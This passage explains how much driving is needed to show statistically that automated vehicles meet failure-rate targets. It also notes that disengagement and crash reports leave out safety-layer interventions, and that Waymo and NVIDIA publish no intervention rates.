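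Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the junction target of one failure in 20,000 hours takes about 60,000 hours of driving without a failure. At exactly that failure rate, the chance of seeing no failures in 60,000 hours would be $e^{-3}$, or 5%. Topan and colleagues give the usual target for fatal failures as one in 10 to 100 million hours. No test fleet can drive enough hours to test that, so they combine road data with simulation.

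Companies that test automated vehicles in California have filed reports on disengagements, the times a test driver took over or the software handed back control. Those reports would not include cases where a safety layer braked and then returned control to the policy. Crash reports leave out interventions that prevented a crash, as well as needless ones that did not cause one.

A large fleet would have enough data to measure how often its safety layer intervenes. Even if the layer intervened only once in 100,000 miles, 200 million miles would contain about 2,000 interventions, enough to estimate the rate to within about 4%. Rerunning those events in simulation without the layer would also show roughly how many interventions were unnecessary. Neither Waymo's account of its layer nor NVIDIA's accounts of its guardrails include such figures.
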